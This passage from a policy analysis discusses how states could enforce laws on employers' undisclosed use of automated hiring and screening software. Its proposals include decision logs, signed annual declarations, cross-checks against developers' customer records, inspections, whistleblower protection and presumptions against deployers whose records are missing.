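The legislature also provided very little money to enforce the law. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, it gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an extra post. The duties apply for only half of that year, and the department can also use its existing staff. Even so, 0.4 of a post over a full year would allow only about 18 investigations of 40 hours each. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many deployers failed to cure their breaches in time, which should at least show whether anyone is enforcing the law.

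### Records and sworn declarations

Inspectors and courts need records, but Colorado's duty to keep them for three years applies only to users of covered technology. An employer that thinks its ranking tool falls outside the law may keep no records, and the attorney general could then struggle to prove that the law covers the tool. A better rule would require records from anyone who uses software for decisions in a field the law lists, even if that use doesn't require a notice.

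The kind of log used to produce the refusal letters would be enough if it also recorded the time of each step and the name of anyone who acted on the application. Storing 10,000 entries costs almost nothing, although keeping them longer gives hackers more to steal. The main weakness is that the deployer keeps the log and could alter it. If the developer's servers also hold a copy, an inspector can compare the two.

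A sworn declaration would address the problem the students had in New York, where they could not tell what an employer's silence meant. Every employer above a certain size would state once a year whether it uses software to screen people, and a named officer would sign the statement. Connecticut has a narrow version, according to Mills, which requires employers that make mass layoffs to disclose in writing whether AI contributed to them.

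The form should ask whether any software rejects, scores, ranks or summarises applications. If it asks whether the employer uses a "covered system", many will answer no, as 23 of the 26 New York employers did. If 50,000 employers each spent two hours a year on the form, at $60 an hour, the declarations would cost them $6 million a year in total. The declarations would also miss some use, because a manager can paste applications into a chatbot without telling the officer who signs the form. Somebody also has to check the answers. A state audit criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report their AI tools, according to City & State (2026).

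### Following the software from its seller

A regulator can easily check the declarations against sellers' records. Colorado requires developers to tell each deployer about important updates and to keep those notices for three years, so a developer's files should contain something close to a list of customers. Suppose the files list 500 employers in the state, and 430 of them have declared that they use screening software. The regulator can then write to the other 70, which is far more efficient than choosing employers at random.

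A purchase does not prove use, though. Some of the 70 may have cancelled the product or bought it for another purpose. Sellers' records also don't cover software that an employer wrote itself, and they help little with general-purpose chatbots, whose developers may not know that a customer is screening applicants. Colorado's duty on developers doesn't apply to a product that nobody marketed, configured, contracted or sold for such decisions. A regulator looking for this kind of use needs evidence from inside the employer.

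### Inspectors and informants

*Null Compliance* interprets New York's law as giving the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state's auditors concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it. A statute should expressly allow the enforcing agency to investigate without a complaint and to demand documents and a demonstration of the software.

An inspector can learn a lot before looking at any code. If the invented employer received its 10,000 applications in a month and had two recruiters with about 320 working hours between them, they could have read 3,840 applications at five minutes each. The employer then has to explain what happened to the other 6,160. Refusals sent at three in the morning, or a few minutes after the application arrived, would be further evidence that a machine made the decisions. But an employer can easily delay its letters until office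 hours, and inspections also take up honest employers' time. Inspectors also need technical help. New York's department could have consulted the city's technology office about its cases but did not.

Recruiters and engineers may know about undisclosed software years before an inspector arrives. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that protecting whistleblowers can counterbalance companies' trade secrecy. It cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he exposed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to several federal inquiries. A statute can void any contract term that stops staff from reporting undisclosed software to the regulator, and let them sue if their employer punishes them for reporting.

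This protection costs the state little, but it is weakest where few people know the secret. If only two recruiters use the tool, the employer can guess who reported it. Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious, so the regulator must check them before it accuses anyone.

### When the records are missing

A deployer that deletes its logs should not be better off than one that keeps them. A statute can create a presumption that software alone made the decision if the deployer can't produce the required records. The deployer can rebut this with other evidence, such as a recruiter's notes. Colorado lets its attorney general adopt presumptions about when software materially influenced a decision, so the state could probably add one about missing records without a new law.

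The presumption would be unfair to a landlord who chose a tenant without software and threw away her notes, so it should apply only to deployers that had screening software available or made more than a certain number of decisions. The presumption also gives a dishonest deployer a reason to invent records, which is why the developer's copy of the log matters. Its main weakness is that it takes effect only once somebody has opened a case, so a regulator would still need a declaration, a seller's records or an informant to know where to look.
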